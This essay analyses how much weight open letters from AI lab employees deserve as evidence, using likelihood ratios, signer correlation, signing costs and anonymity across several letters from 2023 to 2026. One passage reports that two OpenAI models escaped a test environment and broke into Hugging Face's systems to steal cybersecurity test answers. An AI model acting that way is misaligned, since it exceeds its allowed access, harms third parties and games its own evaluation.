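The usual mathematical support for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, the majority is more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. A voter who is right 60% of the time, whichever option is correct, has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, the same 1.5 as before. A majority of thirteen such voters is right about 77% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

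Open letters fail these conditions in several ways. A letter records only the people who agreed to sign, so it is not a vote. The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer. Whether OpenAI cut a test short has one, but whether companies should adopt the letter's four demands may not, because that is at least partly a matter of values.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people who do not influence each other are not necessarily independent. Voters who never speak can still share misleading evidence or the same way of thinking about a problem, and they then tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that sharing the same evidence is normal in court and on many expert panels. If that evidence is misleading,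 everyone can reason well and still reach the wrong verdict.

Statisticians can try to restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared evidence. But in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading, so voters will be more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks Condorcet's other condition. Adding signers to a letter about safety practice can therefore correct for individual misreadings of the evidence inside a company, but not for gaps in the evidence itself.

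### A shared team, source or grievance

The correlation between signers depends on the claim, just as the likelihood ratio does. OpenAI's exit agreements are a favourable case because each departing employee could read their own agreement without relying on a colleague. Several former employees who each described theirs would be close to independent witnesses. Saunders's claim about security is similar, because hundreds of engineers were in a position to know what their own accounts could reach.

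His claim that the Superalignment team struggled to get resources is different. The people who negotiated for computing power would have known what they requested and received, while other members of the team may have heard about it from them. If ten members complained of a shortage, a reader would need to know how many had seen a request refused. Accounts from ten people who each had an experiment delayed would be much better evidence than accounts from ten who had attended the same meeting.

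A shared grievance also makes each signature weaker evidence. Suppose an employee without one would sign a critical letter 6% of the time if safety practice was poor and 4% of the time if it was sound, a ratio of 1.5. Now suppose anger over an exit agreement gives the employee a 50% chance of signing regardless, and the original chances apply otherwise. The two probabilities become 53% and 52%, and the ratio falls to 1.02. Even thirteen independent people with this grievance would have a combined ratio of only about 1.3.

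Colleagues who share a draft can also influence one another's decisions to sign. Someone who sees respected names on a list may sign without weighing their own knowledge, and the next person then sees a longer list. Economists call this an information cascade, and nearly all the information can come from the first few names. Coady drew on the economists' work to explain what was right in Alvin Goldman's principle.

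Neel Nanda had no OpenAI exit agreement to resent, so a reader who knew only about the dispute over those agreements would not have expected him to sign the 2024 letter. That makes his signature one of the more informative ones. But he had nothing of his own to warn about, so his signature supports little beyond the letter's demand for a right to speak.

### Twenty-five signatures, fewer people

The 2024 letter had thirteen signers and the 2025 court brief had twelve. The journalist Sharon Goldman published a list of the former employees who signed the brief, and four of them had also signed the letter by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Removing the duplicates leaves 21 people.

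Even 21 may be too high, because six of the letter's signers were anonymous. Seven people signed the letter by name and twelve signed the brief. Four of them signed both, which leaves fifteen different named people. The anonymous signers may all be additional people, or some or all of them may be among the eight people named only on the brief. Between 15 and 21 people therefore signed at least one of the two documents.

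Counting the same person twice distorts the result most when a reader treats signatures as independent. If every signature were independent and had a ratio of 1.5, 25 people would give a combined ratio of about 25,000, compared with about 5,000 for 21 people and 440 for 15. With a correlation of 0.5, all three totals are equivalent to about 1.9 independent signers, so double counting hardly changes the result.

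Pooling the two lists makes sense only for a claim that both documents support, and the brief had a different main subject, OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit roots. The four people who signed both were at least consistent over ten months. But readers of the 2024 letter could have guessed that these four would be willing to criticise OpenAI again, so their second signatures are less informative than a new person's first.

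### What share of the staff signed?

A signatory count means little without the number of people who could have signed. The 2023 reinstatement letter was signed by 97% of OpenAI's staff, but just over six months later only four current employees signed the 2024 letter. Those four would be 0.5% of the 770 people who worked there in November 2023, or 0.3% of the staff if the company had grown to 1,500 by the time of the second letter.

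The other seven OpenAI signers of the letter and all twelve signers of the brief had left the company. A headcount does not include former employees, so the table uses three possible sizes for that group.

| Former OpenAI staff who signed | If 250 had left | If 500 had left | If 1,000 had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 on the 2024 letter | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 12 on the 2025 brief | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

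These group sizes are assumptions, but the signers were a small minority under all of them. The group was larger in 2025 than in 2024 because more people had left. The pool of potential signers also extended well beyond OpenAI, because the letter was written on behalf of current and former employees of "frontier AI companies" and its signers included two people from Google DeepMind.

The brief's twelve signers cannot be treated as a share of the roughly 30 people in Fortune's count of OpenAI's safety staff, because the signers also included policy staff and may have included people who left before the count began. Still, if only about 30 people were qualified to judge the company's safety work, a dozen critics would be a large share of them.

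### People who did not sign

If 0.5% of employees sign a letter, the other 99.5% can be counted as siding with the company only if they saw the letter, knew enough to judge it and felt free to sign. An employee whom the organisers never approached would be missing from the list whether safety practice was good or bad, so that missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

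Non-signers can count against a claim if they meet all three conditions. Suppose organisers approach twenty well-informed people, each of whom would independently sign 60% of the time if a company had cut a test short and 40% of the time if it had not. Thirteen sign and seven refuse. Each signature multiplies the odds that the company cut the test short by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 6, or about 11. Counting only the signatures would give about 195. Organisers of open letters rarely publish how many people refused to sign.

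Refusals are much less informative when employees are afraid to sign. If the seven who refused would have signed only 6% of the time in the bad case and 4% in the good one, each refusal has a ratio of 94/96, or 0.98, and all seven together reduce 195 only to about 168. A hundred such refusals would have a combined ratio of 0.12 if they were independent, which would be considerable evidence that the test was not cut short. But employees who keep quiet because of the same confidentiality agreement are not independent, just as signers who share a grievance are not. With a correlation of 0.5, the hundred refusals count as about two independent ones, and their combined ratio is 0.96.

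Most of OpenAI's employees in 2024 probably belonged to the group whose silence means nothing, or to the group whose silence means very little.

### Access and a shared outlook

A few signers who saw an event can provide stronger evidence than many who did not. Suppose two engineers ran separate parts of a test, and each one's report that managers cut it short has a likelihood ratio of 5. Together, their reports have a ratio of 25. A thousand colleagues from other departments, each with a ratio of 1.05 and a correlation of 0.1, count as about ten independent signers and have a combined ratio of 1.6. Increasing their number to a million would barely change that ratio.

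The 2025 brief came mostly from former safety and policy staff. The case for giving them extra weight is that they were more likely than most colleagues to see test results, take part in reviews and notice when a deadline cut the work short. They also had the training to tell a weak test from a thorough one. A billing engineer might have left OpenAI with a good opinion of its safety practice simply because the billing team never saw the problems.

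But the same jobs attract people who already think AI is dangerous. They read much the same research and may share a view of how much testing is enough. Alvin Goldman warned that outsiders have great difficulty detecting a bias shared by a whole field, because every expert they consult for a second opinion may have it. He also suggested that members of a research community might exaggerate their evidence to get more funding. A safety team that thinks its company should spend more on safety can be suspected of this even when it is right.

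A shared financial interest does not fully explain their shared outlook. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, told Sharon Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk's suit succeeded. He worked for a competitor by then, so his interests conflicted.

Better access raises each signer's likelihood ratio, while a shared outlook raises the correlation between signers. Suppose twelve safety and policy staff each have a ratio of 2.5, with a correlation of 0.6. They count as about 1.6 independent signers, with a combined ratio of 4.2. Twelve employees from across the company, with a ratio of 1.2 each and a correlation of 0.1, count as 5.7 independent signers but have a combined ratio of only 2.8. The specialists provide stronger evidence despite their similar views. If their individual ratio were 2, the two groups would provide nearly equal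 evidence, with combined ratios of 3.0 and 2.8.

Which consideration matters more depends on what the specialists are asserting. If they report that a review took place after a launch, access is almost all that matters, because their general opinion of AI has little effect on whether they get the dates right. If they conclude that a company took too much risk, that conclusion depends heavily on their shared standard for "too much", and twelve of them may add little to one. Their jobs also gave them better access to some information than to other information. A safety researcher who knew exactly how OpenAI tested a model might have known no more than an outsider about its board's plans for the nonprofit.

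## Why people sign: the 2023 reinstatement letter and Pacing the Frontier

A well-placed employee's signature is useful evidence only if the employee signed because of what they knew. People also sign open letters to draw attention to a cause, to protect their savings, or to prevent something they fear more than the letter's demands, and some disagree with much of what they sign.

### The pause letter

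In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers.

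Almost none of them had much hope of getting a pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the famous signers to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

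Most respondents wanted the attention of regulators, the public or the companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. All the respondents agreed that AI developers were moving too fast. Signing the pause letter was therefore good evidence that someone shared this worry, but not that they supported the pause.

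The study was a course paper with a small, self-selected sample, and many of the respondents were academics, not lab employees. They answered about a month after the letter appeared, when a pause already looked unlikely, so some may have played down their earlier hopes. But even if all 106 people who did not reply had signed in the hope of a pause, roughly a quarter of those contacted did not sign for that reason. Partial disagreement was evidently common, though disagreement as complete as Vardi's may be rare.

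### Four days at OpenAI

The employees who wrote to OpenAI's board in November 2023 used much stronger language. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said the board lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also accused the board of telling the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Their threat was more cautious. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who had quit after the board removed him as a director. They would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated both men. Microsoft had assured them there were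 jobs for everyone.

The list of signers grew quickly. The board fired Altman on a Friday, and about 500 people had signed when the letter became public the following Monday, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The journalist Kara Swisher counted 505 signers out of 700 employees, but the staff was larger, at roughly 770 according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. More than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon and 747 by the end of the day, so about 240 people joined within hours, after most of their colleagues had signed.

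A signature is very weak evidence of what an individual employee thought of Altman, because only 23 of the 770 employees did not sign. If 100 employees had serious doubts about him, at least 77 of them must have signed anyway. Even if every employee without doubts signed, an employee who trusted him would have been at most 100/77, or about 1.3, times as likely to sign as one with doubts. If half the staff had doubts, that ratio would be at most about 1.06.

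Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that a sale of employee shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, had been in its final stages and valued the company at about $86 billion. By Saturday, the day after Altman was fired, three former employees who had planned to take part expected the sale either not to happen or to happen at a lower valuation. After Altman returned, the sale was back on, according to the headline of Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

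The sale gave shareholders a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the board, but that does not show how many signed for that reason. One more signature was unlikely to save an $86 billion deal, so a purely selfish shareholder might have left the signing to colleagues. Peer pressure is harder to avoid, because employees who don't sign have to explain why their own names are missing.

Staff pressed Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, to change sides over the weekend, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, did not sign the letter and later said that there had been pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should have resigned, so his missing signature did not indicate support for the directors. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent new board. The published text does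 ask for two independent directors, so he may have meant the rest of the board.

Some of the pressure to sign may have come from Altman and Brockman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had dismissed Altman. She said the board had heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". McCauley was under oath, but she was passing on what others had told the board, and she had been on the losing side of the dispute with Altman.

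Employees also had to consider who would be running the company a week later. If Altman returned, the few people missing from the list would be easy to identify. The blogger thezvi thought that if many of the non-signers had left within six months, it would mean at best that people who disagreed with the company's direction had felt unwelcome or had come to see their work there as harmful.

### Two explanations under oath

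Sutskever's signature is the clearest case of someone signing a text that he could hardly have believed as written. He had voted to dismiss Altman, and the letter called the directors incompetent and demanded that all of them resign, including him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

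Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, gave a similar explanation at the same trial a few days earlier. She testified that she had signed because she feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she thought was less committed to safety.

Campbell was comparing OpenAI with Microsoft. Someone could have signed for her reason whether they thought OpenAI's safety practice was excellent or poor, as long as they expected Microsoft's to be worse. Her signature is therefore slight evidence that she preferred OpenAI's approach to Microsoft's, and almost no evidence that she was satisfied with either. Signing also did not mean that she was content with the outcome, since she told the jury that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience.

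Both witnesses described their motives two and a half years after the event, and each had a reason to prefer a flattering account. Musk's lawyers had called Campbell, and a witness critical of OpenAI might want to explain why she had once helped to bring Altman back. Testifying under oath does little to make their accounts more reliable, because nobody else can observe a motive. Messages from that weekend would be better evidence. Still, Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal before he signed, which fits his explanation.

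If even a modest number of employees reasoned as these two did, concern about Altman could have been widespread even though nearly all employees signed the letter. The signers agreed that the board's course was worse than the alternative.

### A text that almost anyone could sign

Signers of the pause letter and the reinstatement letter often held weaker views than the text stated, while many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* held stronger ones.

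The statement's 1,134 first-day signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signers wrote that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said the government, industry and society "may need the option to buy time".

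The organisers made it easy to agree. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi pointed out that they wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", asked for preparation instead of action, and did not say how bad the dangers might be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that this was "softpedaling". He suspected that "address emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of AI models breaking out of test environments, while the signers were thinking of machines that could replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign.

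The signers' comments show that people with very different views on slowing AI development accepted the same wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

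Joshua Achiam, who had opposed the Right to Warn letter, and Neel Nanda, who had signed it, both signed Pacing the Frontier in 2026. This shows that people can support pacing while disagreeing about what employees should be free to reveal.

*Pacing the Frontier* is good evidence that many people at the labs, including some of the best informed, took seriously the possibility that AI research would soon be automated. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. They could see how much their own researchers relied on AI. Their companies also had something to gain from the impression that a major advance was near, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Anthropic's report in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code is more useful evidence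 than a signature, because someone with access to the company's records could check the figure.

### Endorsements and self-interest

Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own recent research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman went further the day after publication, saying that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

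If OpenAI helped with the wording, it is no surprise that the text doesn't criticize OpenAI. Whether its tests were excellent or careless, a company would prefer a statement about the whole world's lack of tools to one about its own failings. The fact that the text doesn't criticize a particular lab is therefore not evidence that the labs' safety practice was sound.

Critics saw self-interest in the request. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected several objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Others suspected established labs of seeking rules that would protect them from new competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, an objection to the policy rather than the signers' motives.

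Sinofsky had a point, because a lab can slow its own work. Altman said that OpenAI had paused model training after a security breach that July. The signers had already argued in their text that competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. That explains why a long pause would hurt a lab, but not why a lab could not spend another month testing a model.

The suspicion about competitors is harder to assess. Limits on automated research would restrain the leading labs first, which would cost them money but could also preserve their lead over smaller companies. The critics offered no evidence that anyone signed for this reason. An employee with shares in a leading lab could gain or lose, depending on how a government designed the tools, so it is difficult to treat the signatures as either a sacrifice or lobbying.

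### The signers as a share of each company

Anthropic's employees supplied almost half of the first-day signatures. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the numbers of signers with LinkedIn headcounts, and thezvi reproduced the figures. The table applies those headcounts to the first-day totals in the plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Share of headcount | Position of the company or its leaders |
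|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.6% | Company endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.2% | Company endorsed it and helped with the wording |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% | Some senior executives signed |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No figure | Chief scientist signed; chief executive criticised rival labs |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No figure | Varied |

These shares are approximate. LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of staff, and the Google headcount of 10,219 appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google. Google's signers would be a much smaller share of the whole company.

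The list kept growing after the first day, to 1,224 names on 29 July by thezvi's count and 1,324 a few days later. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written that autumn by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, put the number of OpenAI signers at 394. That is still less than 4% of the company's July headcount.

An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee. Anthropic may attract people who worry more about AI, its staff may have felt encouraged by their chief executive's signature, or the organisers may have had more friends there. None of these explanations depends on how well Anthropic tests its models. Readers could take the high share as evidence that the company's staff had seen something alarming at work or that the company hires careful people. Without more information, the share should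 not change anyone's estimate of Anthropic's safety practice.

The low signing rates suggest that the pressure to sign was much weaker than at OpenAI in 2023. Nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, even though their chief executive did, so a missing name attracted no attention. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore probably better evidence of what the signer believed than a signature on the reinstatement letter.

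### A breach that the signers did not mention

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed the breach that had led it to pause training. Two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing.

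That disclosure is evidence about safety practice at a specific company. It describes a specific test, a control that failed and a delay in noticing the failure, and Hugging Face could confirm part of it. *Pacing the Frontier* mentions none of this. Its closest description of company behavior is a remark about "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Such pressure gives a company a reason to cut tests short, but the company may still complete them.

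Some employees may have signed because of the breach. If so, they were responding to public news, and their signatures add nothing to what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already revealed. An OpenAI engineer who signed after seeing unpublished records of the incident would be a better source, but nobody can identify that engineer from the list.

The list is also a poor guide to how the labs treat employees who raise concerns. Jasmine Wang signed *Pacing the Frontier* and, according to Tomek Korbak and colleagues, coined the term "pacing". OpenAI dismissed her, Korbak and Mikita Balesni within months. The three did not link their dismissals to the petition, and theirs is only one side of the dispute, but they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

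### What a signature costs

A signature that puts someone's job or money at risk is usually better evidence of what they believe than one their employer welcomes, because people have less reason to take that risk for a claim they do not believe.

Suppose that employees sign a statement if making it is worth more to them than it costs. On an arbitrary scale, the statement is worth anything from 0 to 10 to employees who believe it, with every value equally common. To those who do not believe it, it is worth anything from 0 to 4, because they may still want to support their friends or get noticed. If signing costs *c*, then:

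share of believers who sign = 1 − *c*/10

share of non-believers who sign = 1 − *c*/4

The table shows the results for a company with 500 believers and 500 non-believers.

| Cost of signing | Believers who sign | Non-believers who sign | Total signers | Likelihood ratio for belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 825 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 650 | 1.6 |
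| 3 | 70% | 25% | 475 | 2.8 |

The more people stand to lose by signing a letter, the fewer sign and the better evidence each signature is. The reinstatement letter belongs near the top of the table, or above it, because employees may well have had more to lose by refusing to sign. Although the signers were defying the board that controlled their company, Microsoft had promised them jobs, Marc Benioff of Salesforce was publicly offering to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and many of their own managers had signed. According to the Irish Times report, the board was prepared to test whether staff would really leave, but Altman returned before anyone had to carry out the threat.

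Most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also risked very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and almost a quarter of all signers reduced their risk further by withholding their names. Meta's signers took more of a risk. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and described tight control of AI as "abandoning our values". Each of the 62 Meta signatures is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than each of Anthropic's 533. The difference may be small, since Meta's chief scientist had also signed and could offer the others some protection.

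The risk of signing makes a letter better evidence of what signers believe only if it deters non-believers more than believers. If fear of dismissal stops nine out of ten people in both groups, the list shrinks but the ratio of believers to non-believers stays the same. This can easily happen when people are deterred because they have children or insecure visas, whatever they think of the claim.

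Private gains can also offset the harm a signer expects. Suppose a former employee expects criticism of an old company to bring 3 units of harm, through lost friendships and legal worry, and 2 units of benefit, through higher standing among new colleagues. The net harm is 1 unit, and the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.2. Outsiders tend to notice the harms, which signers have good reason to mention, and miss the gains.

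A signer's possible gain is easiest to spot when they work for a competitor. Someone who has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic may benefit if customers and recruits come to think less of OpenAI. But they may also have a financial interest in OpenAI doing well. Todor Markov, for example, still held OpenAI shares when he criticised the company while working at Anthropic. In such cases it matters which interest was larger, but readers often cannot find out.

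Advancing a policy goal is a subtler kind of gain. Employees who have long wanted governments to regulate AI may gladly risk their jobs for a letter that makes regulation more likely. Their sacrifice would be real, and it would be good evidence that they wanted regulation. But it would be much weaker evidence that their company had cut a test short, because they might have made the same sacrifice even if it hadn't.

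Signing was a large personal sacrifice for Sutskever, because he publicly reversed his own decision and endorsed a demand for his own resignation. By his own account, he was trying to save the company, though a reader who judged only by the sacrifice would have concluded that he firmly believed the text. Such a sacrifice is evidence that a signer cared a great deal about something, but the reader still has to work out what it was.

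Signers' concern for their reputations can make their signatures weaker or stronger evidence. Critics of AI companies may gain admirers, speaking invitations and job offers, and a vague accusation can bring these as easily as a precise one. But a critic who wants a lasting reputation for accuracy risks it by making a false claim that others can check.

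## What anonymous signatures add and take away

Readers cannot look up an anonymous critic, who has no public reputation to lose by being wrong. Six of the thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names. These six included all four signers who then worked at OpenAI, while the five OpenAI signers who gave their names had already left the company.

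All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, compared with two of the seven former employees. Chance is a poor explanation for that split. If the six anonymous signers had been picked at random from the eleven, all four current employees would have been among them only about 5% of the time. When OpenAI staff signed a later letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in 2026, 58 of the 330 first-day signers, or 18%, were anonymous. At that rate, four people deciding separately would all have stayed anonymous about once in a thousand times. The four probably didn't decide separately, because anyone who gave a name alone would have drawn all the attention, so the real odds were less extreme. Even so, OpenAI's employees were much more willing to put their names on a letter that the company supported than on one about gag agreements and retaliation.

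Employees who signed anonymously in 2024 had a recent case to consider. Earlier that year, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking information. By his account, which thezvi summarised, the company first gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. This is only his side, but colleagues who believed it had reason to be careful.

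Two former OpenAI employees also signed Right to Warn anonymously, and people who had left could still depend on the company for money. CNBC, as quoted by thezvi, reported that in at least two share sales former employees could sell at most $2 million of their holdings, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. One former employee asked in late May whether OpenAI might exclude people from future sales and had received no answer when CNBC published. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Beth Barnes described subtler pressures, such as a lab becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there.

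The pattern of names is therefore fairly good evidence for the letter's claim that some signers feared retaliation.

### What a missing name hides

A name lets readers find out what a signer did at the company, what they could have seen there and where they went next. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed Right to Warn as former OpenAI employees, and by July 2026 both were on the *Pacing the Frontier* list as Anthropic employees. Readers of their later criticism of OpenAI can take into account that they work for a competitor. Readers can't do the same for Right to Warn's six anonymous signers, or tell whether any of them later signed a statement by name.

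The loss matters most for claims that only some employees could check. Suppose a letter alleges that a company cut a test short. Employees who worked on the test would sign 60% of the time if the allegation was true and 20% of the time if it was false, while everyone else would sign 20% of the time either way. A signature from a named tester has a likelihood ratio of 3, and one from a named salesperson has a ratio of 1. If testers make up a tenth of the staff, the ratio for an anonymous signature is:

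(0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.24/0.20 = 1.2

Anonymity hides a signer's job, so readers can't judge how much the signer knew about safety practice. A tester's signature therefore loses most of its value as evidence, while a salesperson's gets slightly more weight than it deserves. It is a mistake to assume that every anonymous signer is a senior safety researcher, or to ignore anonymous signers altogether.

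Organisers could recover some of the information lost to anonymity by publishing a signer's department. But a line reading "worked on the test, OpenAI" might fit only twenty people, and managers could probably guess which of them had signed. Descriptions that are more useful to readers also tend to put signers at greater risk.

Anonymity makes signers' motives harder to judge, but it removes some bad reasons for signing. Peer pressure was strong in OpenAI's 2023 revolt because colleagues could see whose names were missing. An anonymous signer gets no credit from colleagues and no speaking invitations. In the earlier model of the downside of signing, people who did not believe a statement still valued signing it at 0 to 4, partly because they wanted to be noticed. If anonymity cuts that range to 0 to 2 and the downside to 1, then 90% of believers and 50% of non-believers sign, a ratio of 1.8.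 That is better evidence of belief than a named signature with the same downside (1.2), but worse than a named one with a downside of 3 (2.8).

The totals also make the distinction between named and anonymous signers look sharper than it is. The 867 "named" signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include Roon, the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee, and people who gave a single name, such as Jun at Google and Shu at Anthropic. Colleagues may recognise them at once, but an outsider learns almost as little from these names as from "Anonymous".

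### How organisers check a name they do not publish

Under verified anonymity, an organiser checks that a signer works where they claim to but publishes no name. The organisers of We Will Not Be Divided, the February 2026 letter about military AI, described a procedure with four steps:

1. The signer supplies a work email address or other proof of employment.
2. One organiser reviews the proof.
3. The public list gains a line that gives only the signer's employer.
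4. The organisers delete the signer's personal data within 24 hours.

Verifying an anonymous signature establishes only that an employee of the company signed. That is most of what a reader needs for We Will Not Be Divided, which expressed what employees wanted their leaders to refuse. A recruiter's signature counts as much as a researcher's if the question is how many staff objected. The same check would be much less useful for an allegation about a particular test, because it doesn't show whether the signer had access to information about that test.

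Readers have to trust the organiser who reviewed the anonymous signers' proof of employment. Signers risk their jobs by trusting that organiser with their identity for up to a day. Using a work email address adds another risk, because the employer controls the account and can often see that a confirmation message arrived.

The organisers disclosed errors including a false signature from an outsider and duplicate entries. The false signature shows that someone could get past the check. Duplicates occur because the data is deleted. If an employee signs on Monday and again on Wednesday, the organisers have nothing from Monday to compare with the new entry. Readers could spot a repeated name, but they can't tell whether two lines reading "Anonymous, Google" came from one person or two.

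Organisers can catch duplicate signatures, but doing so weakens the signers' protection. They could store a scrambled code, known as a hash, calculated from each email address, and compare new entries with the stored hashes. An employer that obtained the hashes could run the same calculation on its staff directory and see which addresses matched. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this unless someone obtained the key, but the organisers would still hold information that could expose the signers.

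The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, describes a different system for its open letters. It checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the entries, but it marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration by the signer. An anonymous employee cannot make a public declaration, so their signature can be verified only through private contact with someone the public has to trust.

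A few false signatures matter much less on a long list than on a short one. If 5% of the roughly 225 anonymous entries on We Will Not Be Divided were false or repeated, its total would fall from 450 signatures to about 439. On Right to Warn, a single false entry would be one of only six anonymous signers, and possibly one of only four current OpenAI employees.

Right to Warn's website did not explain how the organisers had checked the six anonymous signers, but there is some indirect evidence that they were genuine. When the letter appeared, Lawrence Lessig was representing Daniel Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees, according to thezvi, and the letter had exactly eleven signers from OpenAI. If they were the same eleven, a lawyer knew who the anonymous signers were. The matching numbers could be a coincidence. The named signers also had reason to keep impostors out, because OpenAI could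 have embarrassed them badly by showing that one of the four "current" employees did not exist, although this would have been hard to prove without knowing the signers' names.

### Comparing the anonymous shares

Anonymous signers made up 46% of the Right to Warn list, about half of We Will Not Be Divided when it had some 450 signatures, and 24% (267 of 1,134) of *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning chief executive Andy Jassy that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the earth. By contrast with the other letters, Paoli (2025) described these signers simply as unnamed in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*.

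Employees seem to withhold their names more often when a letter challenges their own employer. But fear of the employer can't easily explain all of the 24%, and the breakdown by company is even harder to reconcile with that explanation.

| Employer | Anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 67 of 191 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 128 of 533 | 24% |
| Meta | 11 of 62 | 18% |
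| OpenAI | 58 of 330 | 18% |
| Others | 3 of 18 | 17% |

Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, yet 128 of the company's signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. The share was lower at Meta, whose chief executive attacked talk of AI "doom" the same day. Some of Anthropic's anonymous signers were probably worried about strangers online, immigration officials, a future employer or an argument with family. Others may dislike having their names on public lists.

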